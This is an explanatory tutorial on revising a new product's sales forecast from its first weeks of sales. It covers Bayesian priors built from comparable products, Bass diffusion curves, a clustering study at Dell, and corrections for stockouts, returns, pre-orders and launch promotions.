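# Updating a New Product's Sales Forecast from Its First Few Weeks of Sales

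## The task and the basic terms

A new product has no sales history, so forecasters usually base its first sales forecast on the sales records of similar earlier products, called comparable products. After launch, the product's own weekly sales figures arrive, and the forecaster must decide how much to change the forecast in response. The first few figures, known as the prefix, are hard to interpret because a strong opening week can be due to the product's popularity, a launch promotion or luck.

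A hypothetical new product sells 180 units in its first week and 140 in its second, while comparable products sold an average of 100 units a week. One forecaster could predict 100 for the third week because two weeks of sales are weak evidence. Another could predict 160, the average so far, and a third could predict less than 140 because sales fell in the second week. Each forecast depends on how much weight the forecaster gives to the product's own sales relative to the sales of comparable products.

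### Three phases of information

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Forecasting of New Product Life-Cycles via Conditional Diffusion Models*, divide a product's life into three phases according to what the forecaster knows. They adapt the scheme from Lei, Hu and colleagues (2023), who worked with the Chinese retailer JD.com on *New product life cycle curve modeling and forecasting*. Before launch there are no sales, so the forecaster relies on the product's description (category, price tier, brand) and the histories of similar products. In the early post-launch phase, the product has a short, noisy sales history, usually too short to show how sales will rise and fall over its life. The forecaster has to combine this history with the pre-launch information. In the late post-launch phase, the product's own history is long enough for conventional methods to extrapolate from it.

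The week when the late phase starts depends on how erratic the sales are and how long the product will sell. Half of the Intel processors that Zhou and colleagues studied had life cycles of 109 weeks or more, whereas the garments in a widely used fashion dataset sell for twelve weeks. Eight weeks of sales cover about 7% of a 109-week life cycle and two thirds of a garment's. A shop may well clear a garment from its shelves before the late phase begins.

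### Who acts on the revised forecast

Retailers need an updated sales forecast mainly to plan reorders. In *On the use of learning-based forecasting methods for ameliorating fashion business processes*, Skenderi, Joppi and colleagues (2022) describe how a fashion company has to judge, a few weeks after delivery, which items are selling fast enough to run out and which can wait. They distinguish two versions of the task. A company that restocks once or twice needs a forecast of the item's total sales until the end of its life, while one that restocks continually needs only a forecast for the next week, repeated each week.

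*The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) points out that manufacturers planning capacity need to know how large the peak in sales will be and when it will come. The paper adds that a firm may tolerate weak early sales if it has good reason to expect a later take-off. So even an accurate forecast of next week's sales would not be enough to decide whether to build a second production line or withdraw the product.

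The best-known case of acting on early sales comes from fashion skiwear. Fisher and Raman (1996), in *Reducing the Cost of Demand Uncertainty Through Accurate Response to Early Sales*, modelled a manufacturer that shortens its lead times so that it can schedule more of its production after seeing initial demand. The manufacturer, Sport Obermeyer, committed 40% of production in advance, according to Hongmin Li's lecture slides on the paper. The slides also show a markdown season after the full-price season. Surplus stock is sold then, so revising a forecast down early can save a firm from making goods it would later have to discount. Fisher and Raman found that their method cut costs enough to raise profits by 60% compared with the firm's existing, informal way of reacting to early orders, and to roughly quadruple them compared with not reacting at all. By these figures, informal reaction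 had already multiplied profits by about two and a half. The percentages come from one firm in an industry with long lead times, and would not apply to a shop that can reorder overnight.

### Why a short history defeats ordinary methods

Ordinary time-series methods look for a pattern in a series' past values and extend it. ARIMA models, a standard family, predict each value from recent values and recent forecast errors, using coefficients estimated from the series. Skenderi and colleagues say that statistically significant estimates require about 50 observations. The textbook section *Forecasting very short time series* rejects all such thresholds as "misleading and unsubstantiated in theory or practice". It says that the only theoretical requirement is to have more observations than parameters, and that how many more are needed depends on the noise.

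The textbook's position is better argued, but it isn't reassuring for someone with two to eight weeks of sales. The textbook applies an automatic ARIMA procedure to 144 series from a well-known forecasting competition, each with fewer than 20 observations. The procedure weighs a model's fit against its number of parameters. It selected models with no parameters for 54 series, one parameter for 73, and three parameters for only two. Models this simple cannot describe sales that rise, peak and decline.

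Estimating seasonal patterns requires even more data. *Know your time series*, a chapter of a demand-forecasting textbook, puts the minimum for seasonal exponential smoothing at nine quarters or 17 months of data. The chapter takes these figures from *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007), which warns that reaching the minimum does not ensure adequate estimates. A product launched in November has no sales from a previous December, so a forecaster cannot separate Christmas demand from lasting popularity using its sales figures alone.

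Some methods can produce a forecast from two observations. The naive method repeats the last value, so it forecasts 140 for the invented product. Simple exponential smoothing takes a weighted average of past values, here between 140 and 180, and forecasts that number for every future week. A straight line through the two points falls by 40 units a week and goes below zero in week six. None of these methods uses the most informative fact the forecaster has, which is that similar products sold about 100 a week.

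### Prior, likelihood, posterior and predictive distribution

The terms for combining the two sources come from Bayesian statistics. Suppose for now that the invented product has a true weekly level, which is what its weekly sales would average over a very long time under unchanged conditions. Nobody observes this level directly. The prior is the probability distribution the forecaster gives it before seeing any of the product's own sales. The true levels of comparable products averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 40, so the prior has the same mean and standard deviation. The square of that standard deviation, 1,600, is the between-product variance, written τ².

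A product's weekly sales also vary around its true level because of weather, chance and unpredictable orders from a few large customers. This variation is called the observation noise. In the example, its standard deviation is 60, so its variance, σ², is 3,600. The noise in a single week's sales is therefore larger than the variation in true levels between products.

The likelihood measures how probable the observed sales would be under each candidate level. If both kinds of variation follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, sales of 180 and 140 are about 2.7 times as probable for a product with a true level of 160 as for one with a true level of 100. But products that sell 160 a week are uncommon, so the prior makes 100 about 3.1 times as plausible as 160. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, the forecaster's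 revised distribution for the level. In the posterior, 100 is still about 1.1 times as plausible as 160, and the values between them are more plausible than either.

The posterior is centred on 128, with a standard deviation of 29. The estimate has moved 28 units from the prior average toward the product's own average, which is 60 units away. The fraction 28/60, or 0.47, is the data weight w, which depends on τ², σ² and the number of weeks observed.

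The predictive distribution forecasts a week's sales by combining the posterior uncertainty about the level with the noise in that week's sales. For week three it centres on 128 with a standard deviation of 67, the square root of 29² + 60². Before launch the standard deviation was 72. Two weeks of sales have thus cut the uncertainty about the level by more than a quarter, but the uncertainty about any single coming week by only about 7%. The accuracy of the week-three forecast therefore shows little of the update's value.

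Over longer horizons, uncertainty about the level of sales matters more, because weekly noise partly cancels in a ten-week total while an error in the estimated level repeats every week. The predictive distribution for total sales over the next ten weeks centres on 1,282 units, with a standard deviation of 347. A forecaster who treated the estimate of 128 as certain would report a standard deviation of 190 and be badly overconfident.

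This affects how much to order. According to Li's slides, making one unit too few at Sport Obermeyer costs three to four times as much as making one too many. When a shortage costs four times as much as a surplus, the order with the lowest expected cost is the 80th percentile of the predictive distribution. For the invented product over ten weeks, that is about 1,575 units, compared with 1,442 for the overconfident forecaster, who has the same central forecast. *Bayesian Ensembles of Exponentially Smoothed Life-Cycle Forecasts* (Guo, Lichtendahl and Grushka-Cockayne, 2025) therefore aims to forecast the entire distribution of demand, before and after launch.

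### Level, shape and timing

A constant weekly level is a convenient fiction. The sales of most products climb, peak and decline along what forecasters call a life-cycle curve, and Lei and colleagues note that these curves often differ in shape and that promotions add spikes to them. A prefix then has to inform three unknowns at once. One can write sales in week t, leaving out noise, as

L × s(t/T)

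where L is the height of the peak, T is the week in which it comes, and s is a curve scaled to reach a maximum of 1 when t equals T. L is the sales level, T the timing, and s the shape: whether sales start near their peak or far below it, and whether they collapse afterwards or linger. Lifetime sales are approximately L times T times the area under s, so an error in any of the three passes straight into the total.

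The invented product's sales of 180 and 140 units in its first two weeks fit several patterns. The product may be a steady seller with a high level and ordinary noise, a slow climber that had a lucky start, or one that peaked in its first week and is already fading, as a heavily advertised launch might. These patterns imply quite different totals, and with noise of 60 units a week, two weeks of sales are not enough to distinguish them.

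The difficulty would remain even without noise. To see this one needs a definite curve, and the standard one comes from a model that Frank Bass published in 1969. It describes the spread of a new product through a population of potential buyers. In Goodwin and colleagues' account, some people adopt because of outside information such as advertising and media reports, and others because existing owners recommend the product. In each period,

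new adopters = (p + qF)(m − N)

Here m is the saturation level, the number of people who will ever adopt. N is the number who have adopted so far, and F = N/m is the share of m that has adopted. The second bracket is the number of people who have yet to adopt, and the first is the fraction of them who will adopt in the coming period. The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that fraction that does not depend on earlier adopters. The coefficient of imitation, q, determines how much the fraction grows as more people adopt. When q is larger than p, the number of new adopters per period first rises, because each new owner persuades others, and then falls, because fewer people are left to persuade.

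The equation counts first purchases. For a durable product such as a refrigerator, these nearly equal sales in the early years, as Goodwin and colleagues point out, but repeat purchases soon matter more for a product like shampoo. Most attempts at new-product forecasting have dealt with adoption, according to the survey *Forecasting* (2020), so anyone using their methods for a repeat-purchase product has to model the repeat purchases separately.

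Two invented durable products follow the equation exactly. Product A has 3,000 eventual buyers, with p = 0.04 and q = 0.25. Product B has 12,000, with p = 0.01 and q = 0.20.

| New adopters | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 8 | Week 16 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 120 | 144 | 170 | 195 | 252 | 65 | 3,000 |
| Product B | 120 | 143 | 169 | 199 | 360 | 661 | 12,000 |

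After four weeks A has 629 buyers and B has 630. A's sales then peak in week 8 and B's in week 16, and B ends with four times as many buyers. They start alike because, while N is small, the equation is close to pm + (q − p)N. The product pm is 120 in both cases, and q − p is 0.21 for A and 0.19 for B, so early sales barely depend on m itself. The course notes *Product Adoption and Diffusion* go as far as to say that stable estimates of the model require the sales peak, by which time the forecast has lost most of its use.

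All three unknowns affect the fourfold gap. B's peak is 2.6 times as high as A's and takes twice as long to arrive, and these two differences alone would make the ratio more than five. The difference in shape reduces it to four, because A starts at nearly half its peak rate and B starts at less than a fifth of its own. Only information from outside the prefix, such as the size of the market or the histories of comparable products, can help a forecaster tell A from B in week four.

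### What each method updates

Methods for revising the forecast differ mainly in what they update as early sales arrive. The simplest methods update a single number. Guo and colleagues keep a library of life-cycle models, each fitted to one past product. They give the models equal weights before launch and update the weights as sales arrive. Zhou and colleagues use a recurrent neural network, which updates a latent state after each observation. The latent state is a list of numbers that summarises what is known about the product so far.

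| Method | What the prefix updates | What comes from other products |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating of expected sales | A level | The prior average and τ² |
| Fitting a life-cycle curve, such as the Bass curve | Curve parameters, such as p, q and m | Priors for the parameters |
| Reweighting past life cycles | Weights on past products | The library of candidate curves |
| Filters and recurrent networks | A latent state | The starting state and the rule for revising it |
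| Pretrained time-series models | A latent state, computed from the prefix given as input | Patterns learned from large collections of other series |

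## Building the starting forecast from comparable products

All of these methods start from the sales records of other products, so a poor choice of products will make any of them inaccurate. The forecaster first picks comparable products by attributes known before launch and lines up their sales by weeks since launch. The forecaster then separates how much each product sold from when it sold, and estimates an average sales path and the variation around it.

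### Choosing products and preparing their records

Useful attributes for choosing comparable products include type, price, target market and function, according to *Forecasting new products (Part 3)* (2014), a guide from SAS, which sells forecasting software. Customer ratings can't be used because the new product has none yet. Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013), in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*, compared American consumer electronics on 13 attributes, including whether the product was portable, whether a small business would find it useful, and how many days a person on an average income would have to work to buy it.

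When choosing comparable products, how a product was launched can matter as much as the product itself. Wright and Stern, in *Forecasting New Product Trial with Analogous Series*, studied how many people buy a new product at least once in its first year. In controlled test markets, where products reached the shops immediately, 32% of the first year's buyers had bought by week 4, compared with 5% in national launches. A forecaster who used the test-market figure to scale up the first four weeks of a national launch would predict about a sixth of the actual number of first-year buyers.

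Past sales records also need cleaning. In *Product Life Cycle Data-set* (2018), a collection of weekly orders for personal computers, Acimovic, Hu and colleagues found one-time purchases by large customers, negative sales where customers had cancelled orders, and final weeks that depended heavily on management's decisions. If one corporate order made up half of a comparable product's first-month sales, the forecaster should remove it unless a similar order is expected for the new product.

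Lining up sales records by weeks since launch matches their opening weeks but not their calendar dates. Christmas falls in week 6 for a product launched in mid-November and in week 48 for one launched in late January, so averaging the two records would produce a smaller Christmas peak in each of those weeks. For strongly seasonal goods, the forecaster has to remove the seasonal pattern before averaging or use only products launched at the same time of year.

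### Separating scale from shape

In their 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues argue that older products are unlikely to give a reliable estimate of how many people will eventually buy a new one, because markets change in size. They recommend judging comparable products by the pattern of their sales and ignoring the volume. Forecasters then have to estimate the new product's volume another way, such as by surveying potential customers. A shop adding one more T-shirt to its range can estimate volume from past sales more reliably, since its earlier T-shirts sold to much the same customers.

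To separate the pattern of sales over time from their volume, the forecaster divides each product's weekly sales by its total over a fixed period. For example, if one past product sold 400, 300, 200 and 100 units in its first four weeks and another sold 10, 20, 30 and 40, averaging the raw figures gives a path that falls steeply, because the first product sold 1,000 of the 1,100 units. Converting to shares gives 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% for the first product and the reverse for the second, so both count equally. But the average share is 25% in every week, which matches neither product, so averaging works only among products whose sales have roughly the same shape.

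Van Steenbergen and Mes (2020), in *Forecasting demand profiles of new products*, forecast a new product's demand pattern separately from its total demand. They group past products by demand pattern and predict the new product's pattern from its characteristics. For total demand, they predict several quantiles, which give the spread as well as a central figure. On data from several companies, their method beat the benchmarks, with potential inventory savings of around 15%.

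When measuring variation around the average, the forecaster should treat each past product's weekly sales shares as a single path. A product that peaks early has a larger share of its sales than average in the first weeks and a smaller share later. Upper limits set separately for each week would together describe a product with an above-average share in every week, which is impossible because the shares add up to 100%.

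### Estimating the two variances

The invented example assumes a constant weekly level, so its starting forecast needs only an average, the between-product variance τ², and the observation noise σ². Suppose the forecaster has four weeks of sales for each of nine comparable products.

| Past product | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weekly sales | 40 | 55 | 65 | 80 | 95 | 100 | 115 | 150 | 200 |
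| Variance of weekly sales | 1,200 | 1,900 | 2,600 | 2,500 | 3,400 | 3,700 | 4,100 | 5,600 | 7,400 |

The averages differ partly because the products have different true levels and partly because four weeks of sales still contain noise. Averaging over n weeks divides the noise variance by n, so

variance of the observed averages ≈ τ² + σ²/n

The estimate of σ² is the mean of the bottom row, 3,600, so the noise variance in a four-week average is 3,600/4, or 900. The nine averages have a mean of 100, and their squared deviations from it add up to 20,000. Dividing by eight, one less than the number of products, gives a variance of 2,500. Subtracting the noise variance of 900 leaves 1,600 for τ². The square roots of σ² and τ² are 60 and 40, the standard deviations in the example.

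A forecaster who forgot the subtraction would use 50 instead of 40. After two weeks of sales, the forecast would then give the data a weight of 0.58 instead of 0.47 and react too strongly to noise.

Insurers face the same problem when they set a policyholder's premium from a few years of claims. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* calls σ² the "expected value of the process variance" and τ² the "variance of the hypothetical means". A study note from the Society of Actuaries proves that the standard estimators of both are unbiased, meaning they are right on average over many samples.

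Any one estimate of τ can still be far off. If true levels and noise are both normally distributed and the noise variance is known, an estimate of 40 from nine products is compatible at the 95% level with any τ from about 16 to 91. The data weight after two weeks could then be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.82. Forty products with the same spread would narrow the range for τ to 28–57. So the width of the prior, which largely determines how the forecaster should react to early sales, is often the least certain number in the calculation.

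With few products, the subtraction can give a negative number, which software usually replaces with zero. Using that zero would mean ignoring the new product's sales altogether. But a zero from nine products more likely means that the sample was too small to detect the differences between them. The estimate of τ² comes out too high when a product's good weeks come in runs, perhaps because an advertisement lifts sales for a month. Averaging then removes less noise than the formula assumes, and the leftover noise is counted in τ².

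The values in the bottom row of the table also rise with those in the top row, so a single σ² is too large for slow sellers and too small for fast ones. Working with the logarithm of sales often reduces this problem.

### Few close matches or many loose ones

A short list of close matches should have a smaller τ, since similar products ought to sell similar amounts, but its average is less reliable. Suppose we have four weeks of sales for each of five close matches, whose true levels have a standard deviation (τ) of 25. Allowing for the error in their average, the standard deviation for a new product's level is about 30. With forty loosely similar products and a τ of 40, it is about 41, so the short list is better. But if the five are no more alike than the forty, the short list gives a standard deviation of about 46, and the longer list is better. The choice depends on whether the attributes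 used to pick the close matches predict sales.

Similarity weighting is a compromise that keeps many products but counts the closest most. Zhou and colleagues measure the distance d between the new product's attributes and those of each past product, and give the past product a weight proportional to

exp(−γd²)

where γ controls how fast the weight falls with distance (their network then learns how to use the weights). With γ at 0.5, products at squared distances of 1 and 3 get 73% and 27% of the weight. With γ at 2 they get 98% and 2%, and the forecaster is in effect relying on one product. Distances also depend on units: a price recorded in cents would swamp every other attribute, so attributes need a common scale before anyone computes a distance.

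In 2013, Goodwin and colleagues tested whether choosing similar older products improves the forecast for a new one. They used 23 electronic products launched before 1995 to forecast the annual sales of 21 launched later. For each new product, they took the Bass coefficients p and q from one or more older products. They measured errors as a percentage of the new product's average annual sales.

| Source of p and q | Mean error |
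|---|---|
| Best single product, picked with hindsight | 30% |
| Most similar product | 65% |
| One product picked at random | 69% |
| Average of the five most similar | 53% |
| Average of all 23 | 53% |
| Regression on product attributes | 54% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics | 69% and 103% |

Forecasts based on the most similar product were not significantly more accurate than those based on a random one. Using several products helped, but adding more than five or six made little difference, even when the researchers picked them at random. For personal video recorders, the error was 269% using the three most similar products, compared with 116% using all 23.

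These errors also make the methods look more accurate than they would be in practice, because the researchers gave every method a market size fitted to the new product's own later sales, which no real forecaster would have. The errors of around 50% therefore come almost entirely from predicting the shape and timing of sales.

The regression did find that some of the 13 attributes were related to p and q, and the researchers suggest that irrelevant attributes may have obscured the useful ones in the distance measure. This is a reason to test an attribute on past launches before using it to select products. A product's broad category may not be enough for choosing comparable products. When the same researchers analysed 54 products in five groups, from agricultural equipment to consumer electronics, they found no significant difference in p or q between the groups after allowing for launch date,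 market size and length of record.

Wright and Stern got better results from an even simpler use of past launches. For each week, they averaged the share of first-year buyers that earlier products had reached, then divided a new product's number of buyers so far by that average. For 12 varied national launches, 13 weeks of data gave an average error of 13% in the year-end figure, compared with 28% for the best conventional model. The error was 84% with four weeks of data and 57% with eight. The method suits a quarterly review better than a decision in the first month, and it forecasts first purchases, not total sales.

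### Clustering: the Dell study

Clustering sorts past products into groups and forecasts a new product from its group's typical path. Hu, Acimovic and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Forecasting new product life cycle curves* on 170 Dell computer products. Customers had ordered about four million units of these products over three and a half years.

The researchers first fitted Bass curves, polynomials, triangles, and trapezoids to each product's past orders. Fourth-order polynomials fitted best, and the triangles and trapezoids fitted almost as well. More than a fifth of the products had no period of steady sales between growth and decline, so a triangle described them best. Kellogg Insight's *How to Predict Demand for Your New Product* (2017), an article on the research, points out that a manager can draw a triangle from three numbers: how long the product will sell, when sales will peak,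 and how high the peak will be.

Hu and colleagues then grouped the products, either by known characteristics or by the shape of their curves. The *Appendix for "Forecasting New Product Life Cycle Curves"* (2017) details the second method, which measures how different two curves are by multiplying the ordinary distance between them by a factor that depends on whether they rise and fall together. The factor is 0.24 for curves that move together and 1.76 for curves that move in opposite directions. The researchers chose four groups because adding more barely reduced the differences within each group.

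The typical curve supplies only a shape. To turn it into a forecast in units, the planner still has to provide the launch season, the planned end of life and an estimate of total demand.

Grouping products by curve shape and using triangles and trapezoids gave the best forecasts, with mean absolute errors about 2 to 3% below those of Dell's own forecasts. The 2017 version, *Forecasting Product Life Cycle Curves*, reported a reduction of 3 to 4%, and Kellogg Insight reported 9% from an even earlier version with 133 products. The small published reduction of 2 to 3% is the figure to use.

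The results in the appendix suggest that clustering accounts for only part of the improvement over Dell's forecasts. On the 45 products with Dell forecasts available, using one curve for all products gave an error about 1.9% lower than Dell's, and grouping by shape reduced the error by a further 2.0%. Across 161 products, grouping by shape reduced the error by 5.0% and grouping by product category by 3.4%. The shape groups may have benefited from leakage, the use of information unavailable at launch. A firm with a few dozen past launches could reasonably start with one average curve and add groups only if they improve forecasts of later launches.

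### Hindsight, missing failures and changing markets

People tend to choose comparable products that are recent or easy to remember, according to the 2014 review by Goodwin and colleagues. The first candidates often keep their influence even after someone suggests better ones. SAS adds that people are reluctant to predict that their own product will fail, so they ignore or give less weight to similar products that failed.

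A forecaster who chooses the comparable products after sales begin makes a different error by counting the early sales twice. Suppose the new product sells 180 units in its first week, and the forecaster decides that it belongs instead with past products 7, 8 and 9, whose average is 155. The week's sales have raised the prior from 100 to 155, and they will raise the forecast again when the forecaster combines them with that prior. Writing down the products and their weights before launch prevents this.

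Hindsight also makes forecasting by analogy look better than it is. In the 2013 experiment, the best single match, identified afterward, had an error of 30%, compared with 65% for the match picked in advance using similarity scores. A case study that presents a well-fitting predecessor after the event therefore understates the error a forecaster would face at launch.

Libraries of past products often leave out failures. A product that a shop withdraws after three weeks may never enter the database, and researchers who fit curves need long sales histories, which short-lived products lack. Goodwin and colleagues excluded products with fewer than five annual sales figures from their 2013 library and acknowledged that this can bias forecasts toward successful products.

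If the firm had deleted the three slowest sellers from the nine invented products, the remaining six would average 123 units a week, and the estimate of τ would fall from 40 to 29. The starting forecast would be too high and its range too narrow, so the forecaster would be too slow to lower it after poor early sales. The forecaster can avoid this by starting with a list of everything the firm launched, including withdrawn products. If the sales records no longer exist but the firm knows that a quarter of its launches failed, it can assign a quarter of the prior's probability to low sales.

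Even a complete library goes out of date. Goodwin and colleagues found that q averaged 0.485 higher for products launched after 1995, after adjusting for record length. Regression on the older products underestimated the newer products' q by 0.26 on average, so it predicted slower word-of-mouth growth than occurred. Recent products avoid much of this problem, but their histories are short and may not yet include the peak. The 2014 review suggests estimating the trend in q and adjusting the older products' values for it, but notes that no tests of this adjustment were known.

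### Widening the prior and checking its width

Some of the newer products in the 2013 study had values of p and q unlike those of any older product. The 2014 review says forecasting by analogy may be inadvisable for radical innovations. A forecaster with nothing better can keep the average of the comparable products but widen the prior around it.

Past launches can show how much to widen the prior. The forecaster finds earlier products that were unlike anything before them and measures how far their average sales over four weeks differed from the average of their predecessors. Suppose these differences have a standard deviation of 85. Squaring this and subtracting the noise variance of 900 gives a τ of about 80. Because the predecessors are a poor guide, this prior gives more weight to early sales. The invented product's first two weeks would have a data weight of 0.78, and the estimate of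 its level would be 147 instead of 128.

A normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 80 puts about 11% of its probability below zero. Sales cannot be negative, so a wide prior works better on the logarithm of sales. Another option is to mix two priors with, for example, 80% probability on the usual one and 20% on a much wider one. Early sales near 100 then keep most of the weight on the usual prior, while sales far from 100 shift weight to the wider one.

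Any prior needs checking against past launches. The forecaster removes one product at a time, builds the prior from the others, and sees where the removed product falls. The comparison must account for the noise in the observed average and the error in the prior's mean. If the distribution is normal, about 80% of launches should fall within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. Seven of the nine invented products, or 78%, fall within that range.

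That looks fine, but nine launches are too few to tell a range that catches 80% from one that catches 60%. The individual misses are more informative. A forecast from the other eight products has a mean of 87.5 units a week and a standard deviation of 37.5, so product 9, which sold 200, is three standard deviations above the mean. On a logarithmic scale it is only two above, and the slowest seller is two below, so the logarithmic prior describes these products better.

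Leaving out one product at a time still lets later launches help predict earlier ones. In a market where q is rising, that would hide the error that Goodwin and colleagues found by separating products launched before and after 1995. Wright and Stern's method had an average error of 13% at 13 weeks when they left out one national launch at a time. The error was 26% on 34 new drugs that were not used to build the method, though smaller survey panels may explain some of the difference. A stricter check is to build each prior only from products launched earlier, using only the sales the firm had recorded by the new product's launch date.

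## Correcting the first sales figures before using them

To update the starting forecast, the forecaster needs the new product's own early demand, meaning what customers would buy in an ordinary week if the product were in stock at its normal price. Recorded sales often differ from this demand because empty shelves lower them, while stocking orders, pre-orders and launch promotions raise them. The number of stores selling the product may also change from week to week.

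### What the sales record counts

A manufacturer's sales record usually counts shipments to retailers. If 100 stores each order 12 units to fill their shelves, the record shows 1,200 units before any customer has bought one. This initial stocking usually appears as a very large first order, then a gap, then smaller orders. Checkout data from the retailers solve the problem. Without them, the manufacturer can work out customer purchases by subtracting the increase in retailers' stocks from its shipments. If the stores still hold 1,000 of the 1,200 units at the end of week one, customers bought 200.

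Pre-orders cause a similar spike when a firm collects them for weeks and records them all on the delivery date. Suppose 60 of the hypothetical product's 180 first-week sales were pre-orders. Demand therefore rose from 120 new orders in week one to 140 in week two, even though recorded sales fell. The forecaster should date each sale to the day the customer ordered and start the weekly series at launch. The 60 pre-orders then fall outside the series but still count toward lifetime sales.

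Returns distort the latest weeks most, because customers have had less time to send things back. If customers eventually return 20% of what they buy, sales of 180 units will shrink to 144, but a record that deducts only the nine units returned so far shows 171. The forecaster can subtract each return from the week of the original sale, then lower the sales figures for recent weeks by the returns still expected, estimated from how quickly customers returned past products.

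### Sales per store in stock

Retailers often add a new product to their stores over several weeks, so total sales can grow even when sales per store do not. This probably explains much of the gap that Wright and Stern found between test markets and national launches.

Suppose a different product sells 100 units in its first week and 180 in its second, while the number of stores stocking it doubles from 50 to 100. Total sales have risen by 80%, but sales per store have fallen from 2.0 to 1.8. Extending the trend in total sales gives a forecast of 260 units for week three. Multiplying the latest sales per store by the planned number of stores gives 180 if the retailer stays at 100 stores and 270 if it expands to 150.

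The rate may have fallen from 2.0 to 1.8 because the stores that joined in week two are smaller, not because customers are losing interest. If the original 50 stores sold 100 units again, their rate is still 2.0, and the new stores sold 80 units, or 1.6 each.

Stockouts could also explain the fall. If 20 of the 100 stores ran out halfway through week two, the product was on sale for 630 store-days instead of 700. Sales of 180 over 630 store-days come to 2.0 per store per week, the same as in week one. This calculation includes what the 20 stores sold before they ran out, because leaving those stores out would remove the places where the product was selling fastest.

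Counting days assumes that customers buy at a steady rate. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides hourly sales and stock records for 863 perishable products at 898 stores in China. On weekdays, sales peaked at 9 am and 4 pm, so a product that ran out at 3 pm missed one of the two busiest times. A better correction divides the day's sales by the share of daily demand that normally comes before the time the product ran out. This requires detailed records, because a one-day stockout typically lowers a week's sales by only about 10%, which is easy to miss in a weekly total.

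### Sold-out weeks

When a product sells out and nobody records the customers who could not buy it, the forecaster knows only that demand was at least as large as the stock. Statisticians call such an observation censored.

Suppose the stores had received only 60 units of the invented product for its first week and had sold them all. The estimate of the weekly level should then rise from 100 to 111, because a popular product is more likely to sell out than an unpopular one. A forecaster who took 60 as the demand would instead lower the estimate to 88. Lariviere and Porteus (1999), in *Stalking Information*, analyse a retailer that updates its estimate correctly as it learns about a new product, and in their model too a stockout is a sign of larger demand.

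The correction is to change the likelihood for sold-out weeks:

likelihood of a level = product of f(sales | level) over weeks with stock left × product of P(demand ≥ stock | level) over sold-out weeks

Here f is the probability density of a sales figure. The forecaster would use this density for every week if nothing had sold out. Suppose the stores had only 180 units in week one and sold them all. Demand of at least 180 is about four times as probable for a product with a true level of 160 as for one with a level of 100. For demand of exactly 180, the ratio is 2.3. After uncensored sales of 140 in week two, the estimated level is 137, compared with 128 if 180 had been the full demand in week one. The estimate's standard deviation is 30 instead of 29, because "at least 180" is a less precise observation than 180.

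*The Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off in the Newsvendor Problem* (Besbes, Chaneton and Moallemi, 2017) points out that censoring rules out a simple update formula for most distributions. If there is only one unknown, the forecaster can still do the update in a spreadsheet with one row for each possible level.

Dropping the sold-out week because its true demand is unknown would leave only the 140 and an estimate of 112. That estimate would probably be too low, because products tend to sell out in weeks of high demand, so the remaining weeks are slower than average.

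In *Tobit Exponential Smoothing*, Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2024) measured the effect of ignoring censoring. They simulated demand with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, capped sales at several stock limits, and compared ordinary exponential smoothing with a version that allows for censoring. The table also gives the average after dropping sold-out periods, calculated from the same distribution.

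| Stock limit | Periods sold out | Forecast from capped sales | Average without sold-out periods | Forecast allowing for censoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 16% | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| 100 | 50% | 92 | 84 | 100 |
| 90 | 69% | 86 | 77 | 100 |

At every limit, dropping the sold-out periods is worse than keeping their capped sales figures unadjusted. Capped sales also vary less than demand. With a limit of 100, the ordinary method estimated a standard deviation of about 12 instead of 20, so a firm that orders to a high percentile of the forecast would order too little even if the average were right.

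The simulation favors the corrected method, which had long series to learn from and assumed the right distribution. Capped sales contain no information about how demand is distributed above the stock limit, a problem that *Learning When to Restart* (2025) also raises. If a new product sells out every week, the demand estimate depends heavily on the prior and the assumed shape of the distribution.

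Uncorrected forecasts can also cause further stockouts. Pedregal and colleagues simulated a store that sets each day's stock from its latest forecast, using real sales of hobby goods in Wisconsin as the true demand. When the store aimed to meet all demand on 70% of days, one bad forecast led to a stockout, and the lower sales then reduced the next forecast. The corrected method recovered from this, but the ordinary method never did. When the store aimed for 99%, stockouts were rare and the two methods had almost the same bias.

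Wang and colleagues first estimated the demand lost during stockouts in the Chinese grocery data, then trained forecasting models on the corrected figures. Their best model's forecasts were 7.4% too low when trained on raw sales and 0.6% to 2.8% too high after correction. The average error fell from about 32% to 29%. For slow sellers, which include many new products, forecasts were only 1.7% too low with raw sales and 0.2% to 9.2% too high after correction, depending on how the researchers estimated the lost demand. However, they could test forecasts only in periods without stockouts. Those periods probably had below-average demand, so the test may understate how low the raw-sales forecasts were and overstate how high the corrected ones were.

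A retailer could order extra stock so that stockouts censor less of the demand. Besbes and colleagues found that a retailer who ignored the value of learning and ordered only for the current period usually did almost as well. The exceptions combined great uncertainty about demand, little noise and frequent stockouts. Not seeing lost sales always cost significantly more than ignoring learning. Counting the customers who ask for a sold-out product, or click on it online, may therefore be more useful than a better ordering rule.

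### Promotions and season

A launch promotion produces high opening sales and a drop when it ends, but a product that is losing its appeal can show the same pattern. If the only promotion was in week one, the forecaster can't tell the two causes apart from the new product's sales alone. The forecaster therefore needs to estimate from other products how much a similar promotion multiplies sales, and divide the week-one sales by that factor.

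Promotion factors vary widely. In the grocery data, the median promotion multiplied sales by 1.43, and the middle half ranged from 1.05 to 2.06. If the invented product's 180 units came from a promoted week, dividing by the median gives 126. Dividing by the ends of the range gives 171 and 87, so the product could be selling well above the average of comparable products or somewhat below it. The forecaster should therefore give a promoted week a larger noise variance than an ordinary one, so that it counts for less. Because these factors come from grocery discounts, a firm with enough past launches should estimate its own.

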